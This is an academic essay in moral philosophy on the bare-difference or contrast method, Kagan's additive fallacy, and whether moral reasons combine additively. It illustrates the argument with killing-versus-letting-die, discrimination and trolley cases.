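To remove this difference, Hill adds a man, here called Evans, who finds his cousin face down in the water, as Jones does, but insists on killing him rather than letting him die. Jones and Evans have the same options, and Hill judges that Evans acts worse than Jones. He also thinks Evans acts worse than Smith, who could not have got the inheritance by letting the child die. Hill argues that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. This is a positive use of a matched pair, so if the pair is fair, it refutes Rachels without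 any premise about other pairs.

Critics question whether the comparison is fair, because Evans wants to do the killing himself and Jones has no such preference. They suspect that we are condemning Evans's character and mistaking this for a judgment about his act. Hill replies in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* that the badness of the preference itself needs explaining. A murderer who insists on wearing a green shirt is no worse for it, because the colour of the shirt doesn't matter. So if insisting on killing does make Evans worse, killing must matter morally.

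The reply is clever, but a preference can be bad because of the motive that usually accompanies it. A man who insists on drowning the child himself probably enjoys it, and enjoying it is bad whether or not killing is worse than letting die. We could stipulate that Evans doesn't enjoy it, but then it is hard to understand why he insists on doing it himself, and hard to trust our reactions to him.

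Zak Kopeikin tried to remove the preference. In his version, each man finds his cousin unconscious in the water and doesn't care whether he kills the child or lets him die. Each tosses a coin. One gets heads and holds the child under, and the other gets tails and watches him drown. Hill agrees that the two men seem equally bad, but he doesn't trust this reaction because the coin draws attention to luck. He compares them to two drunk drivers who go onto the same pavement in the same way, one of whom happens to hit a family. When we dwell on the luck, the drivers also seem equally bad, even to people who think consequences matter. Hill concludes that the men with coins would seem equally bad whether or not killing is worse, so the case can't show whether it is. He says the same about Smith and Jones, where the luck is in the child's fall.

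He is probably right that luck blurs differences, but luck does not erase large ones. If the coin decided whether a man drowned the child or pulled him out, few people would think the two acts equally bad. So Kopeikin's pair is still some evidence that any difference between killing and letting die is small, at least when both men are this callous.

Hill gives another pair of cases, neither of which involves someone with a murderous temperament. In one, over four years, you spend $3,400 on video games, fancy beer, dental work, internet service and books for your children, when the money could have saved a child's life. In the other, you get the same things in return for pressing buttons that cause a child to die. Hill thinks spending the money is permissible and pressing the buttons is not. Most people will agree, but the cases are not obviously matched. In the first case, for example, other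 people could also have saved the child, and they share the responsibility for not doing so.

Because of these difficulties, Hill relaxes what "exactly alike" means. On one of his two proposals, the cases must be as similar as they can be, given that one is a killing and the other is not. On the other, they may also differ in ways that result from the difference being tested. He adds that if no pair meets even these standards, that counts against Rachels, because his argument needed such a pair.

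### Why ethicists keep using it

Part of the contrast strategy's appeal is its resemblance to a controlled experiment. To test a fertiliser, a gardener puts two similar plants in similar pots and feeds only one. Comparing her roses with her neighbour's wouldn't isolate the fertiliser's effect, because the soil, light and variety also differ. Morally relevant features likewise tend to occur together in real cases. Killings usually come with malice, and racial discrimination usually comes with contempt, poverty and a history of other refusals. An invented pair of cases can separate these features when no real pair does.

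The method also seems to isolate how much a factor contributes, but a measurement from one pair of cases applies to other cases only if the factor contributes the same amount in each. Suppose two hiring decisions are alike except that one employer rejects a man for his sex, and that decision is worse. The difference seems to be the weight of the sex-based reason in that job. The refuge calculations assumed that the weight was the same across jobs when they gave the reason against rejecting the man a strength of 4 in all three. The gardener would repeat her trial in other soils before making a similar assumption. She can also measure with a ruler, while a philosopher has to rely on the judgments of readers, who often already have a view about the answer.

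### Two landlords

Cole and Dunn each have one flat to let and two applicants, one Black and one white, who are equally able to pay the rent. Both landlords choose the white applicant and send the Black applicant the same polite letter. Cole does it because he doesn't want a Black tenant, while Dunn decides by tossing a coin. Both rejected applicants find similar flats at the same rent the next day, and neither ever learns why he was rejected. Both landlords then sell their flats, so neither will refuse anyone again.

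Most readers will think that Cole's refusal is worse. Under the positive use, this shows that rejecting someone because of his race counts against an act in at least one case, even though the two applicants lost exactly the same thing. This is awkward for anyone who thinks only harm to the applicant matters. A defender of that view can reply, as Rachels's defenders reply to Hill, that we are judging Cole's character and not what he did. Knight might say the same of the islander who would have kept both coconuts.

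The pair does not show that race counts against an act in every case, such as that of the employer who prefers Disadvantaged applicants. It also does not show why Cole's reason counts, because his refusal differs from Dunn's in two ways: he selects by race, and he does so out of contempt. To separate these, we would need another landlord who selects by race without contempt, perhaps to protect a tenant from violent neighbours. Some philosophers doubt that race can ever be varied while everything else stays the same.

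Suppose a reader sees no difference between Cole and Dunn, because both applicants were housed within a day. Under the negative use, she must conclude that a racial reason never makes any refusal worse in itself, whether it comes from a landlord, an employer or a school. Few people would draw such a general conclusion from two cases, and she doesn't need to. She can say that Cole's reason made no difference to this refusal and leave open whether racial reasons make other refusals worse.

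## Why is it a fallacy to demand a difference in every pair of cases?

A reader who sees no difference between Cole's refusal and Dunn's can still think that racial reasons matter in other cases. Kagan (1988) gave the best-known defence of this position in *The additive fallacy*. He argued that philosophers who generalise from one matched pair assume a particular picture of how moral reasons combine. He wrote mainly about killing and letting die, but his argument applies to any factor, including race and sex.

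### From one pair to every pair

Rachels needs the ubiquity thesis to draw a conclusion about doctors from his example of two wicked cousins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kagan's wording of the thesis: if a factor is genuinely relevant, then for any pair of cases that differ only in that factor, "the cases in that pair will differ in moral status".

One of Kagan's complaints is that people who reason like this can reach opposite conclusions, depending on which pair they start from. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* (Woollard 2012) gives a pair that supports the opposite conclusion from Rachels's. You work for a mountain rescue service and are driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital. They will die unless they get treatment in time. You see a boulder rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. If you stopped to save him, Alastair and Bryan would die, so you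 drive on. In the matching case, the boulder is blocking the road, and the only way through is to push it towards Charlie, which will crush him.

Woollard thinks you may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the other. Either way, Charlie dies or the two patients do, and the only difference seems to be whether you kill him or let him die. Now put her pair next to Rachels's:

1. Killing is worse than letting die in the mountain rescue pair.
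2. Killing is no worse than letting die in the bathroom pair.
3. If a factor makes a difference in one matched pair, it makes a difference in all of them.

These claims can't all be true, since 1 and 3 together imply that 2 is false. Defenders of Rachels will want to give up 1, perhaps by finding some further difference between the two rescues. Hill gives up 2. He writes of a similar conflict, between Rachels's cases and his own, that at least one of the intuitions "must be mistaken", and he tries to explain how people came to make the mistake. But nobody has to be mistaken unless 3 is true. Kagan gives up 3, so he can accept both that killing is worse on the hillside and that it is no worse in the bathroom.

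Anyone who takes Kagan's option should explain what stops killing from mattering in the bathroom case. According to Woollard, Kagan's general answer is that other features of a situation can undermine or override the significance of a feature that normally counts.

Self-defence makes it easier to accept that a factor can matter in general without making a difference in every pair of cases. Suppose a man with a knife is chasing you, and you can save yourself either by pushing him into a pit or by not warning him about a pit in his path. Many people would think you may do either and that pushing him is no worse. They would not infer that killing is never worse than letting die. They would say that by attacking you he has lost the protection that normally makes killing someone so hard to justify.

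### Adding up reasons

Kagan thinks that people who rely on the ubiquity thesis also rely on the *additive assumption*, which may be why they accept the thesis. On this assumption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also quotes, the status of an act is the sum of "the separate positive and negative effects of the individual factors".

If two shopping baskets differ only by a pear and cost the same, we can conclude that pears are free only if the shop has no special offers. Suppose the shop gives away a pear with every melon, and both baskets contain a melon. The totals will be equal, but a customer who buys a pear without a melon will have to pay for it.

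Keeling turns the additive picture into a precise model. He treats each morally relevant factor as a variable *x*, which is 1 if the factor is present and −1 if it is absent. Each factor also has a fixed weight *w*, which is positive if the factor's presence counts for the act and negative if it counts against. A heavier reason has a weight further from zero. For *n* factors, the total is:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

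The act is then permissible if and only if the total meets a threshold. Keeling's *weak threshold* requires a total of at least 0, while his *strict threshold* requires a total greater than 0. The weak threshold corresponds to Gardner's rule, which settled the case of the refuge's receptionist.

The model also requires reasons to be *separable*, meaning that we can work out how much each reason contributes without knowing what the others are. This makes the ubiquity thesis true in the model. Let *w* be a factor's weight and *R* the total of everything else. The total is *R* + *w* if the factor is present and *R* − *w* if it is absent, so the difference is 2*w* whatever *R* is. A factor with any weight therefore changes the total in every matched pair. If it changes nothing in even one pair, its weight must be 0, and it never matters. Rachels's inference is good if morality works like this.

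Kagan asks why the governing function, the rule that turns an act's features into its moral status, should be addition instead of, say, multiplication.

How wrong it is to risk other people's safety depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and these two factors seem to combine by something like multiplication. If the harm would be trivial, making it more likely hardly matters. On an empty road, careless driving endangers no one else, but that doesn't show that the probability of a crash never matters.

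Or perhaps an act is only as wrong as its worst feature. In that case, a murderer who tramples his victim's flower beds on the way in acts no worse than one who keeps to the path, even though trampling someone's flower beds is wrong.

Keeling gives a proof that some simple patterns can't come from any weighted sum. His example, from the philosopher John Horty, is about whether to go for a run. Heat is a reason not to run, and so is rain, but they are less of a reason together than either is alone, because rain makes heat easier to bear. Suppose that I should run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but not if it is only one of them. Let *w*₁ be the weight of heat and *w*₂ the weight of rain. With the weak threshold, we need:

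- hot and raining: *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0
- hot and dry: *w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0
- cool and raining: −*w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0
- cool and dry: −*w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 0

If we add the second line to the third, everything on the left cancels and we get 0 < 0, so no such weights exist.

In another of Keeling's examples, a bomb will destroy all life on Earth if a switch in London and a switch in Chicago have opposite settings. Both switches are up, and a villain in each city plans to flip the local one at midnight, without knowing about the other villain. If only the London villain gets past the guards, we should panic. If the Chicago villain does too, the London villain's success saves us. Keeling doesn't think such examples refute the additive assumption, since its defenders can say that the reason that really counts is the explosion, not a villain getting past the guards. But the examples show that the assumption is a substantive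 claim that needs a defence.

Kagan's diagnosis needs one qualification, because the ubiquity thesis could be true even if the additive assumption is false. If other circumstances only ever doubled or halved a reason's weight, and never reduced it to nothing, the reason would still make some difference in every matched pair. A philosopher could therefore reject the additive assumption and still defend the ubiquity thesis, but she would have to argue that nothing ever cancels the factor's force. The self-defence case suggests that this will be difficult for killing, and a single matched pair could not establish it for any factor.

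### Different verdicts and different degrees

"Making a difference" can mean changing whether an act is permissible, or changing how strong the case against it is. Suppose an employer has one job and two equally good applicants, a man and a woman. She turns the man down, either because he lost a coin toss or because he is a man. The job is either ordinary office work or the night job at the refuge, where the residents fear having a man on duty. Using Keeling's model, we can give the factors these weights:

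- *s* is 1 if she turns him down because he is a man and −1 if she tosses a coin. Its weight is −2.
- *r* is 1 if the job is the night job at the refuge and −1 if it is the office job. Its weight is 3.
- *e* is 1 because the woman would do the job equally well, which is a reason for giving it to her. Its weight is 3, and it is present in all four cases.

The total for turning the man down is −2*s* + 3*r* + 3*e*:

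| | Office job | Night job at the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2, permissible | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, permissible |
| Because he is a man | −2 − 3 + 3 = −2, wrong | −2 + 3 + 3 = 4, permissible |
| Cost of selecting by sex | 4 | 4 |

(The −3 in the office column appears because Keeling counts the absence of a reason for an act as a reason against it. That is debatable, but if absent factors scored 0 instead, selecting by sex would still cost the same in both columns.)

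Selecting by sex makes an otherwise permissible rejection wrong for the office job, but the rejection for the night job is permissible either way. The employer's selecting by sex counts against the rejection exactly as much in both cases. Someone who looked only at the night job and demanded a different verdict would wrongly conclude that selecting by sex doesn't count against the rejection. Demanding a different verdict in every pair is a mistake even if reasons add up, because a factor can make an act worse without making it wrong.

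Similarly, two acts can both be wrong although one is much worse. Rachels took account of this by asking whether Jones behaved any better than Smith, rather than arguing that killing and letting die are equivalent because both men acted wrongly.

Verdicts have misled people in the debate about the trolley problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think she may turn it. From cases of this kind, Derek Parfit concluded that we have no reason against redirecting a threat just because it is already heading towards one group and not another. Frances Kamm replied with a case in which there are five people on each track. If nothing counted against turning the trolley, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander turned it, but she clearly must not. Kamm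 concludes that if she may turn the trolley in the original case, she may do so despite a difference between turning it and leaving it alone.

Her method is to take away the benefit that was hiding the reason. We could do the same for the night job by imagining residents who don't mind having a man on duty. If the rejection then seems wrong, selecting by sex does count against an act, at least when the residents aren't afraid. To conclude that it also counted in the original case, but was outweighed by the residents' fear, we must assume that the reason kept its weight when we changed the residents. Somebody who rejects the additive assumption may deny this. Kamm's five-against-five case has the same limitation. It shows that there is a reason against redirecting a threat when the numbers are equal, but we need a further step to conclude that the same reason is present but outweighed when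 the numbers are five and one.

Now suppose that the residents' fear works as a disabler. We can represent this by multiplying the first term by *m*, which is 1 for the office job and 0 for the night job. The total becomes −2*sm* + 3*r* + 3*e*:

| | Office job | Night job at the refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2, permissible | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, permissible |
| Because he is a man | −2 − 3 + 3 = −2, wrong | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, permissible |
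| Cost of selecting by sex | 4 | 0 |

The verdicts are the same as before in all four cases, but selecting by sex no longer counts against a decision at the refuge. Someone who compares the two night-job rejections will correctly judge that neither is worse than the other. She would be wrong to conclude that selecting by sex never counts against a decision, because it does in the office cases. Her mistake is to demand a different *degree* of wrongness in every pair. That demand is reasonable if reasons add up, since the total must then change by 2*w* every time, but not if one factor can stop another from counting.

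Kagan charges his opponents with the fallacy of demanding a difference in every pair of cases. As he states the additive assumption, an act's moral status is the sum of its factors' separate contributions, which is more fine-grained than a verdict such as "permissible" or "wrong". Someone who demands different verdicts is mistaken whether or not the additive assumption is true, so we can correct her without Kagan's argument. We need his argument to answer an opponent who admits that verdicts are too crude and asks only whether one act is even slightly worse than the other, but still generalises from a single pair.

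Writers on discrimination make the same demand. Thomsen presents one of Lippert-Rasmussen's arguments against the disrespect account. Its first premise is that, all else equal, a wrong-making factor makes an action intuitively worse. Thomsen notes that this premise relies on intuition to track moral differences, and replies that applied ethicists widely accept that it can. This reply addresses doubts about our intuitions, but not the possibility that disrespect makes only some acts of discrimination worse, in which case we would correctly intuit no difference in some pairs.

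### How features can interact

Kagan's argument shows that the governing function *might* not be a sum, and several philosophers have given reasons to think it isn't. The oldest comes from G. E. Moore, who in 1903 described an *organic unity*, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore was writing about the value of things and situations, not about whether acts are right, but the structure is the same. Brown points out that a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well may beat a team of brilliant individualists, and that a knife and fork are much more useful together than separately.

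Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, uses numbers to explain Moore's moral example, punishment. Suppose that a crime has a value of −5, and that the pain we inflict on the criminal also has a value of −5, as it would anywhere else, but that together they create an additional good of +6. The crime and the punishment then come to −4, which is slightly better than the crime alone. Moore would call this combination good *as a whole*, because of what the two evils create together, but not good *on the whole*, because the world would have been better without either the crime or the punishment.

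Dancy's numbers also tell us what happens when we inflict the same pain on an innocent person:

| | No pain inflicted | Pain inflicted |
|---|---|---|
| No crime | 0 | −5 |
| Crime | −5 | −5 − 5 + 6 = −4 |

Inflicting the pain makes things worse by 5 if there was no crime and better by 1 if there was. This difference of 6 does not belong to the crime or the pain taken separately, which conflicts with the claim Kagan rejects, that each individual factor makes its own separate contribution. Counting the combination as one more item on the list would preserve addition, but not that claim.

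Brown discusses another example, which Graham Oddie took from Kant. On Kant's view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. A simple additive argument seems to refute this. The only difference between the happy person and the unhappy one is their happiness, and that difference is the same whether both are virtuous or both are vicious. So if happiness makes things better in one pair, it must make them better in the other, and Kant is wrong.

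Kant may well be wrong about this, and many people think that it is a good thing when anybody is happy, even a scoundrel. But it would be astonishing if we could show it in three lines without saying anything about happiness or vice. The argument works only because it assumes from the start that happiness makes the same contribution in every life, which is what Kant denied. (Brown blames a careless definition of additivity for this, and doesn't think that every version conflicts with Kant.)

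According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm's *principle of contextual interaction* holds that a property can have a different effect in one context than in another. For example, killing might make an act worse on the hillside but not in self-defence, and selecting by sex might count against the office employer but not against the refuge.

Jonathan Dancy's *holism* goes further than Moore's view that the parts of a whole keep their own value while the whole gains or loses something extra. Dancy thinks the value of a feature can itself change from one context to another. Moore thinks a criminal's pain is as bad as anyone else's, but a holist can say that it is not bad at all, or even that it is good. If we give the pain a value of +1 when there has been a crime, the total is −5 + 1 = −4, the same as Moore's.

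Both descriptions can give the same total in every case, so comparing whole cases cannot show which is correct. The choice still matters, because on Moore's view there is something to regret about the pain, and on the holist's view there may not be. The same is true of the dispute over whether the rejected man's complaint at the refuge is outweighed or disabled.

Holists need to explain why a feature counts in one place and not in another. In his book *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Dancy separates the features that count for or against an act from the features that affect *whether*, or *how much*, something else counts. The fact that I am the only person near someone who has fallen in the street is not an extra reason to help, alongside her need for help. It makes her need a stronger reason for me. He has four names for features of this kind, which we can illustrate with a promise to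 meet a friend and picture as multipliers:

| Dancy's term | What it does | Multiplier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Lets the reason count | 1 if present, 0 if absent | I made the promise freely |
| Disabler | Stops the reason from counting | 0 | My friend threatened me until I promised |
| Intensifier | Makes the reason stronger | More than 1 | My friend has flown in specially |
| Attenuator | Makes the reason weaker | Between 0 and 1 | My friend has half forgotten about it |

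In the hiring example, a disabler at the refuge reduced the weight of the reason against selecting by sex from 4 to 0. If every other employer in town had already turned the man away because of his sex, that might be an intensifier, raising the weight to 8. If he had an equally good job waiting for him, that might be an attenuator, reducing it to 2. An attenuator still leaves some difference between the two cases in a pair, but the difference can be too small for anyone to notice.

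Anyone who applies one of these terms has to explain why it fits. Suppose a man defends his club's refusal to admit women by calling its traditions a disabler. He would have to explain why tradition removes the usual reason against excluding people, as we can explain why threats stop a promise from binding. He would also have to accept the same explanation when it counts against him.

### What one pair can still show

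Kagan's argument doesn't undermine the use of matched pairs to show that a factor can matter, since that use doesn't rely on the ubiquity thesis. One fair pair with a difference is enough to show this. But if reasons don't combine by addition, we can't assume that the factor matters in every case or by the same amount.

A pair in which we see no difference is still evidence, and it needs an explanation. The factor may never matter, something in these particular cases may disable it, or an unnoticed difference between the cases may make up for it. There may also be a moral difference that we can't detect. Woollard reports Kagan's worry that people who use the contrast strategy assume our intuitions are perfectly accurate, so that we would notice if one act were even slightly worse than another. She also cites Richard Trammell's similar point about wine tasting. If we add the extremely bitter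 juice of green persimmons to two different wines, we may not be able to tell them apart, even though they are still different wines.

Hill tests explanations of this sort by asking whether they give us an independent reason to distrust the judgment, such as evidence that people judge badly in cases where luck is prominent. A "mere just so story" only describes how the judgment could be mistaken. The same test applies to the claim that a factor has been disabled. In the self-defence case, we have a reason to think that the attack changes what we may do to the attacker, and we can check it by imagining that he drops the knife and runs away. Pushing him into a pit then seems much worse than failing to warn him about one.

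We can also vary the case of the two landlords. The reader who saw no difference between them put this down to the quick rehousing. Suppose instead that both applicants spend three months in a hostel. Their losses are still equal, so if Cole's refusal now seems worse than Dunn's, the racial reason matters after all, and the quick rehousing probably disabled it or made it too weak to notice. If she still sees no difference, she has a little more evidence that the racial reason doesn't matter, and she could try cases with an employer, a school, or a landlord who turns people away every week. If she never found a difference, it would become unreasonable to keep suggesting new disablers, and she could fairly conclude that racial reasons do not make refusals worse in themselves. Her conclusion would rest on the number and variety of the cases, and one convincing counterexample would be enough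 to overturn it.

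## Can the assumption that moral factors add up be defended?

Testing a moral factor in one case after another is slow, and a new case can always overturn the result. If moral factors added up, one pair of cases that differed only in that factor but were morally equal would show that the factor carries no moral weight. Kagan argued that people who use this contrast strategy assume that factors add up, which leaves open whether they could defend the assumption.

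### Basic and derivative reasons

The fact that a shop is open gives me a reason to walk there, but only because I need bread. Philosophers call such a reason *derivative*, because a more *basic* reason explains it. According to Keeling, Roger Crisp proposed in 2000 that moral theorists should look for the reasons we can safely assume are additive. On this view, only the basic reasons have to add up.

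Horty's runner example shows how the proposal works. No weighted sum of heat and rain gives the right verdicts, but heat and rain matter only because they make running unpleasant. If we list discomfort as the factor instead, the irregularity disappears, since a more uncomfortable run is a worse one.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons*, also objects that Dancy's examples of holism involve reasons that are not ultimate. He adds that some principles are hard not to see as invariant, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. Such invariance is weaker than additivity, because a reason could always count against an act without always counting by the same amount.

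The proposal looks promising for discrimination. Suppose we list "chosen by race" as a factor. It seems to count against Cole, the landlord who doesn't want a Black tenant, but not against a film director who considers only Black actors for the part of Frederick Douglass. If we list "treated as an inferior" instead, the exception vanishes:

| Decision | Chosen by race? | Treated as an inferior? | Does this count against it? |
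|---|---|---|---|
| Cole turns away a Black tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The director considers only Black actors | Yes | No | No |
| A waiter ignores a white customer in shabby clothes | No | Yes | Yes |

The bus driver who sends a Black passenger to the back to save her from a beating is harder to classify. If he treats her as an inferior, a defender of additivity must say that this counts against his act as heavily as it would against a bigot's, although her safety outweighs it. If that seems too harsh, the defender can deny that the driver treats her as an inferior. Unless defenders first explain what treating someone as an inferior involves, they can deal with any awkward case in one of these two ways. Keeling similarly argues that without a list of basic reasons, an additivist can always deny that the reasons in a counterexample are basic.

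Additivity among basic reasons would only partly rescue the contrast strategy. If it holds, and Smith, who drowned his cousin, acted no worse than Jones, who watched his cousin drown, then this one pair shows that killing is not a basic reason against an act. But killing could still matter derivatively. A doctor who kills a patient may betray the trust that patients place in doctors, and Smith held no such position. Rachels' question about doctors would therefore remain open.

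To get further, he would have to know that killing carries no basic reason in the hospital case, and he can't learn that from the bathroom case. We also can't find out which factors are basic by checking which ones make the same difference in every case, because the point of relying on one pair of cases was to avoid checking them all.

### Counting the same thing twice

Brown defends additivity in another way, by arguing that its critics attack a careless version of it. His subject is the value of states of affairs, not the wrongness of acts. Write *v*(X) for the value of X's being true. *Naive additivity* is then the claim that, for any X and Y:

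*v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(Y)

Brown's proof that this is absurd takes three steps:

1. Put X in both places: *v*(X and X) = *v*(X) + *v*(X).
2. "X and X" is the same proposition as X, so *v*(X) = 2*v*(X).
3. So *v*(X) = 0.

X could be a child's recovery or a famine, so nothing would be good or bad. (Brown credits Oddie with deriving this result from a closely related condition.)

The mistake is double counting. In Brown's sense, one proposition is part of another if the other entails it. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" overlap, because each entails "she is virtuous or happy", and naive additivity counts that shared part twice. Someone who adds the price of a bed with a mattress to the price of a mattress with a pillow makes the same error. Brown's corrected version is:

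*v*(X and Y) = *v*(X) + *v*(not-X or Y)

"Not-X or Y" is equivalent to "if X, then Y", which is what Y adds once we have X. If we replace Y with X, the added part becomes "if X, then X". That is trivially true and has no value, so the proof no longer works.

The correction also makes room for Kant's view of happiness and virtue. Under naive additivity, happiness makes a difference of *v*(happy) − *v*(unhappy) whatever the person's character. Under the corrected version, the difference is:

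- in a virtuous person, *v*(if virtuous, happy) − *v*(if virtuous, unhappy)
- in a vicious person, *v*(if vicious, happy) − *v*(if vicious, unhappy)

These are differences between different propositions, so one can be positive and the other negative.

Brown illustrates Kant's ranking with values of 6, 4, 2 and 0 for the four combinations of character and happiness. To write these as sums, we divide each combination into its smallest parts, each of which rules out exactly one other combination. Using Brown's method, the value of ruling out a combination is 4 minus that combination's own value:

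| Part | Virtuous, happy | Virtuous, unhappy | Vicious, unhappy | Vicious, happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not virtuous and happy | – | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Not virtuous and unhappy | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Not vicious and unhappy | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| Not vicious and happy | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

We could draw up a table like this for any four values, because the 4 is their sum divided by three. Additivity therefore puts no limit on how we value complete situations, and Brown thinks that only those values matter in practice. Nobody can win the lottery or be killed without one of the two happening, so there is little point in asking how good the "or" is by itself. He allows that additivity matters for things whose parts can exist alone, such as paintings, but thinks it implausible there, because two dull halves may make a striking contrast.

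This does not help someone who generalizes from one pair of cases to all pairs. In the table, happiness adds 2 to the value of a virtuous life and subtracts 2 from that of a vicious one. Brown preserves additivity by giving up the constant difference that Rachels needed, and he suggests calling Kagan's fallacy the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

Rachels's defenders need not accept naive additivity either. Keeling's weighted sum adds only the factors on a fixed list, so it never adds a factor to itself, and its weights need not be zero. But Rachels's defenders must choose a list without overlaps. "He turned her down because she is a woman", "he treated her as an inferior" and "he denied her an equal chance" may all be true of one refusal without being three complaints to add together. Barry Maguire and Justin Snedegar discussed such overlaps in 2020. In their abstract, listed in PhilArchive's *Citations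 of The additive fallacy*, they describe the overlaps as a threat to the weighing model, which they hope to rehabilitate.

Oddie's version of additivity, which Brown reports, requires only that there be *some* list of independent factors whose values add up. For Kant's view, we can replace the factor "happy" with "gets what she deserves". On Brown's numbers, virtue is then worth 4 and getting one's deserts is worth 2, and these values add up to the correct total in all four cases. This is the same strategy as Crisp's, but here we can check whether it succeeds.

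The assumption that moral factors add up fails for the refuge if the residents' fear disables the rejected man's complaint. The totals in that version were 2 for a coin toss at the office, −2 for rejecting him by sex there, and 6 for either method at the refuge. In a two-by-two table with additive totals, opposite corners have equal sums. Four cases can be sorted by two independent yes-or-no factors in only three ways. Here the opposite corners sum to 8 and 4 under two of the sortings and to 0 and 12 under the third, so the totals are not additive under any of them.

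We can restore addition by listing "rejected for his sex when the job doesn't call for it" as a factor, with a weight of −4 when present and 0 when absent. But this factor can't be present at the refuge, so addition would hold there only because no two refuge cases could differ in it. Keeling notes that when factors can't vary independently, their separability is trivial.

### When one reason is enough and when it takes two

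Keeling thinks we should reject the additive model, even as an account of basic reasons, because it can't fit two ordinary patterns at once. In the first, either of two reasons is enough. Suppose you promised your grandmother that you would give to homeless people if you had the means, and you pass someone in need. The promise would be reason enough to give, and so would kindness. In the second, both reasons are needed. A witness may affirm that she saw the defendant plotting against the state only if this is true and saying so would be just, which it might not be if he had good cause to oppose the state.

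Because Keeling scores an absent reason as −1, the total when only one of the two is present is *w*₁ − *w*₂ or −*w*₁ + *w*₂, depending on which. The two patterns require opposite verdicts on these totals:

| Rule | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible if the total is at least 0 | *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≥ 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0: possible with equal weights | *w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0: adding them gives 0 < 0 |
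| Permissible if the total is above 0 | *w*₁ − *w*₂ > 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ > 0: adding them gives 0 > 0 | *w*₁ − *w*₂ ≤ 0 and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ 0: possible with equal weights |

Whichever rule we adopt, we lose one of the patterns. Keeling considers four repairs:

- **Changing the threshold from case to case.** We would need something to set it. The verdicts can't, because the threshold is supposed to explain them. A ranking of reasons can't either, because the same two reasons can follow both patterns. In court, honesty and justice are both needed, but either is enough reason to tell a friend that the examiners have given you her high mark and her your low one. If we leave it to judgement, either some principle guides the judgement and does the real work, or the verdict is arbitrary.
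- **Adding a constant to every total.** On Keeling's scoring, the constant must be positive for one pattern and negative for the other. He also objects that nothing in our deliberation corresponds to it.
- **Making the weights imprecise.** Suppose each reason weighs somewhere between 0.5 and 1. When only one is present, the total lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If an act is permissible when *some* total in the range is positive, either reason is enough. If *every* total must be positive, both are needed. Neither rule gives both patterns.
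- **Scoring an absent reason as 0.** If the total must be above 0, either reason can now be enough. But for both to be needed, neither weight could be above 0 although their sum was. If a total of 0 is good enough, an act with no reasons for it is always permissible.

Keeling's algebra is sound, but it has less force against weighing in cases of discrimination, because it assumes that all other considerations balance, and in these cases there is usually a standing reason against the act. Suppose, as before, that the reason against rejecting a man for his sex has a strength of 4, and that absent reasons score 0. If two reasons for rejecting him have a strength of 3 each, one gives 3 − 4 = −1 and both give 6 − 4 = 2, so both are needed. If they have a strength of 5 each, one gives 5 − 4 = 1, so either is enough. Keeling accepts that a constant can solve the problem when absent reasons score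 0, but objects that the constant is mysterious. In this case, the constant is the strength of the applicant's complaint about losing a job because he is a man.

The dilemma also concerns how to get from a total to a verdict. Someone who asks only whether Smith acted even slightly worse than Jones can compare their totals without a threshold.

Some philosophers doubt that considerations always add up to a total. In a forthcoming paper, P. Quinn White argues that a film's misogyny could bear on its aesthetic value without being one contribution to an overall score. This view may suit critics better than employers, because a critic can call a film beautiful and misogynistic without giving an overall verdict, while the refuge has to decide whether to hire the man.

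### Comparing cases without adding

One way to defend case comparison without additivity is to draw a weaker conclusion from it. In *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument*, Perrett denies only that there is a moral difference that depends *solely* on the distinction between an act and an omission. If "solely" means "whatever else is true", one pair of cases with no moral difference is enough to prove him right. But killing could still be worse than letting die in most hospitals, so the conclusion would no longer settle what doctors may do.

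In *Between the Horns of the Negative-Positive Duty Debate*, Heidi Malm, who defends the contrast strategy, describes the difficulty that any defence faces. Malm writes that some philosophers hold that duties not to cause harm are stricter than duties to prevent it, while others hold that the two are equally strict, and that each side has persuasive examples but faces equally persuasive counterexamples. Kagan can accept all of these examples, just as he can accept both verdicts about the mountain rescue and the bathroom.

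In *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants*, Nye (2014) makes the more ambitious argument that diverting a trolley to save five people is morally equivalent to taking one person's organs to save five. In his trolley case, a trolley is heading for five children, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one child, Bugsy. In his transplant case, a surgeon can save five children only by taking Bugsy's organs. In a survey he cites, 90 per cent of people accepted diverting the trolley and 92 per cent condemned the transplant. Nye turns the first case into the second in eleven steps, none of which, he says, matters any more than the victim's skin colour.

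The first step changes which trolley kills Bugsy. Moving a section of track now saves the five but connects a second trolley's line to his. To test whether this matters, Nye offers three options:

1. Divert the first trolley onto a track where it kills two children, Freddy and Suzy.
2. Move the section of track, so that the second trolley kills only Bugsy.
3. Do nothing, and let the five die.

If a moral constraint forbade the option that kills one child but not the option that kills two, you should kill the two. Nye thinks you could never justify that to Freddy's and Suzy's parents.

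He also checks the test on a difference that many people do think matters. Seven children are about to suffer organ failure, and you can get drugs to a group of five or a group of two. You could also give the drugs to the two and then kill Bugsy for his organs, which would save the five. Only one child would die that way, but it seems right to treat the five and let the two die. So the test doesn't automatically favour the option with fewer deaths.

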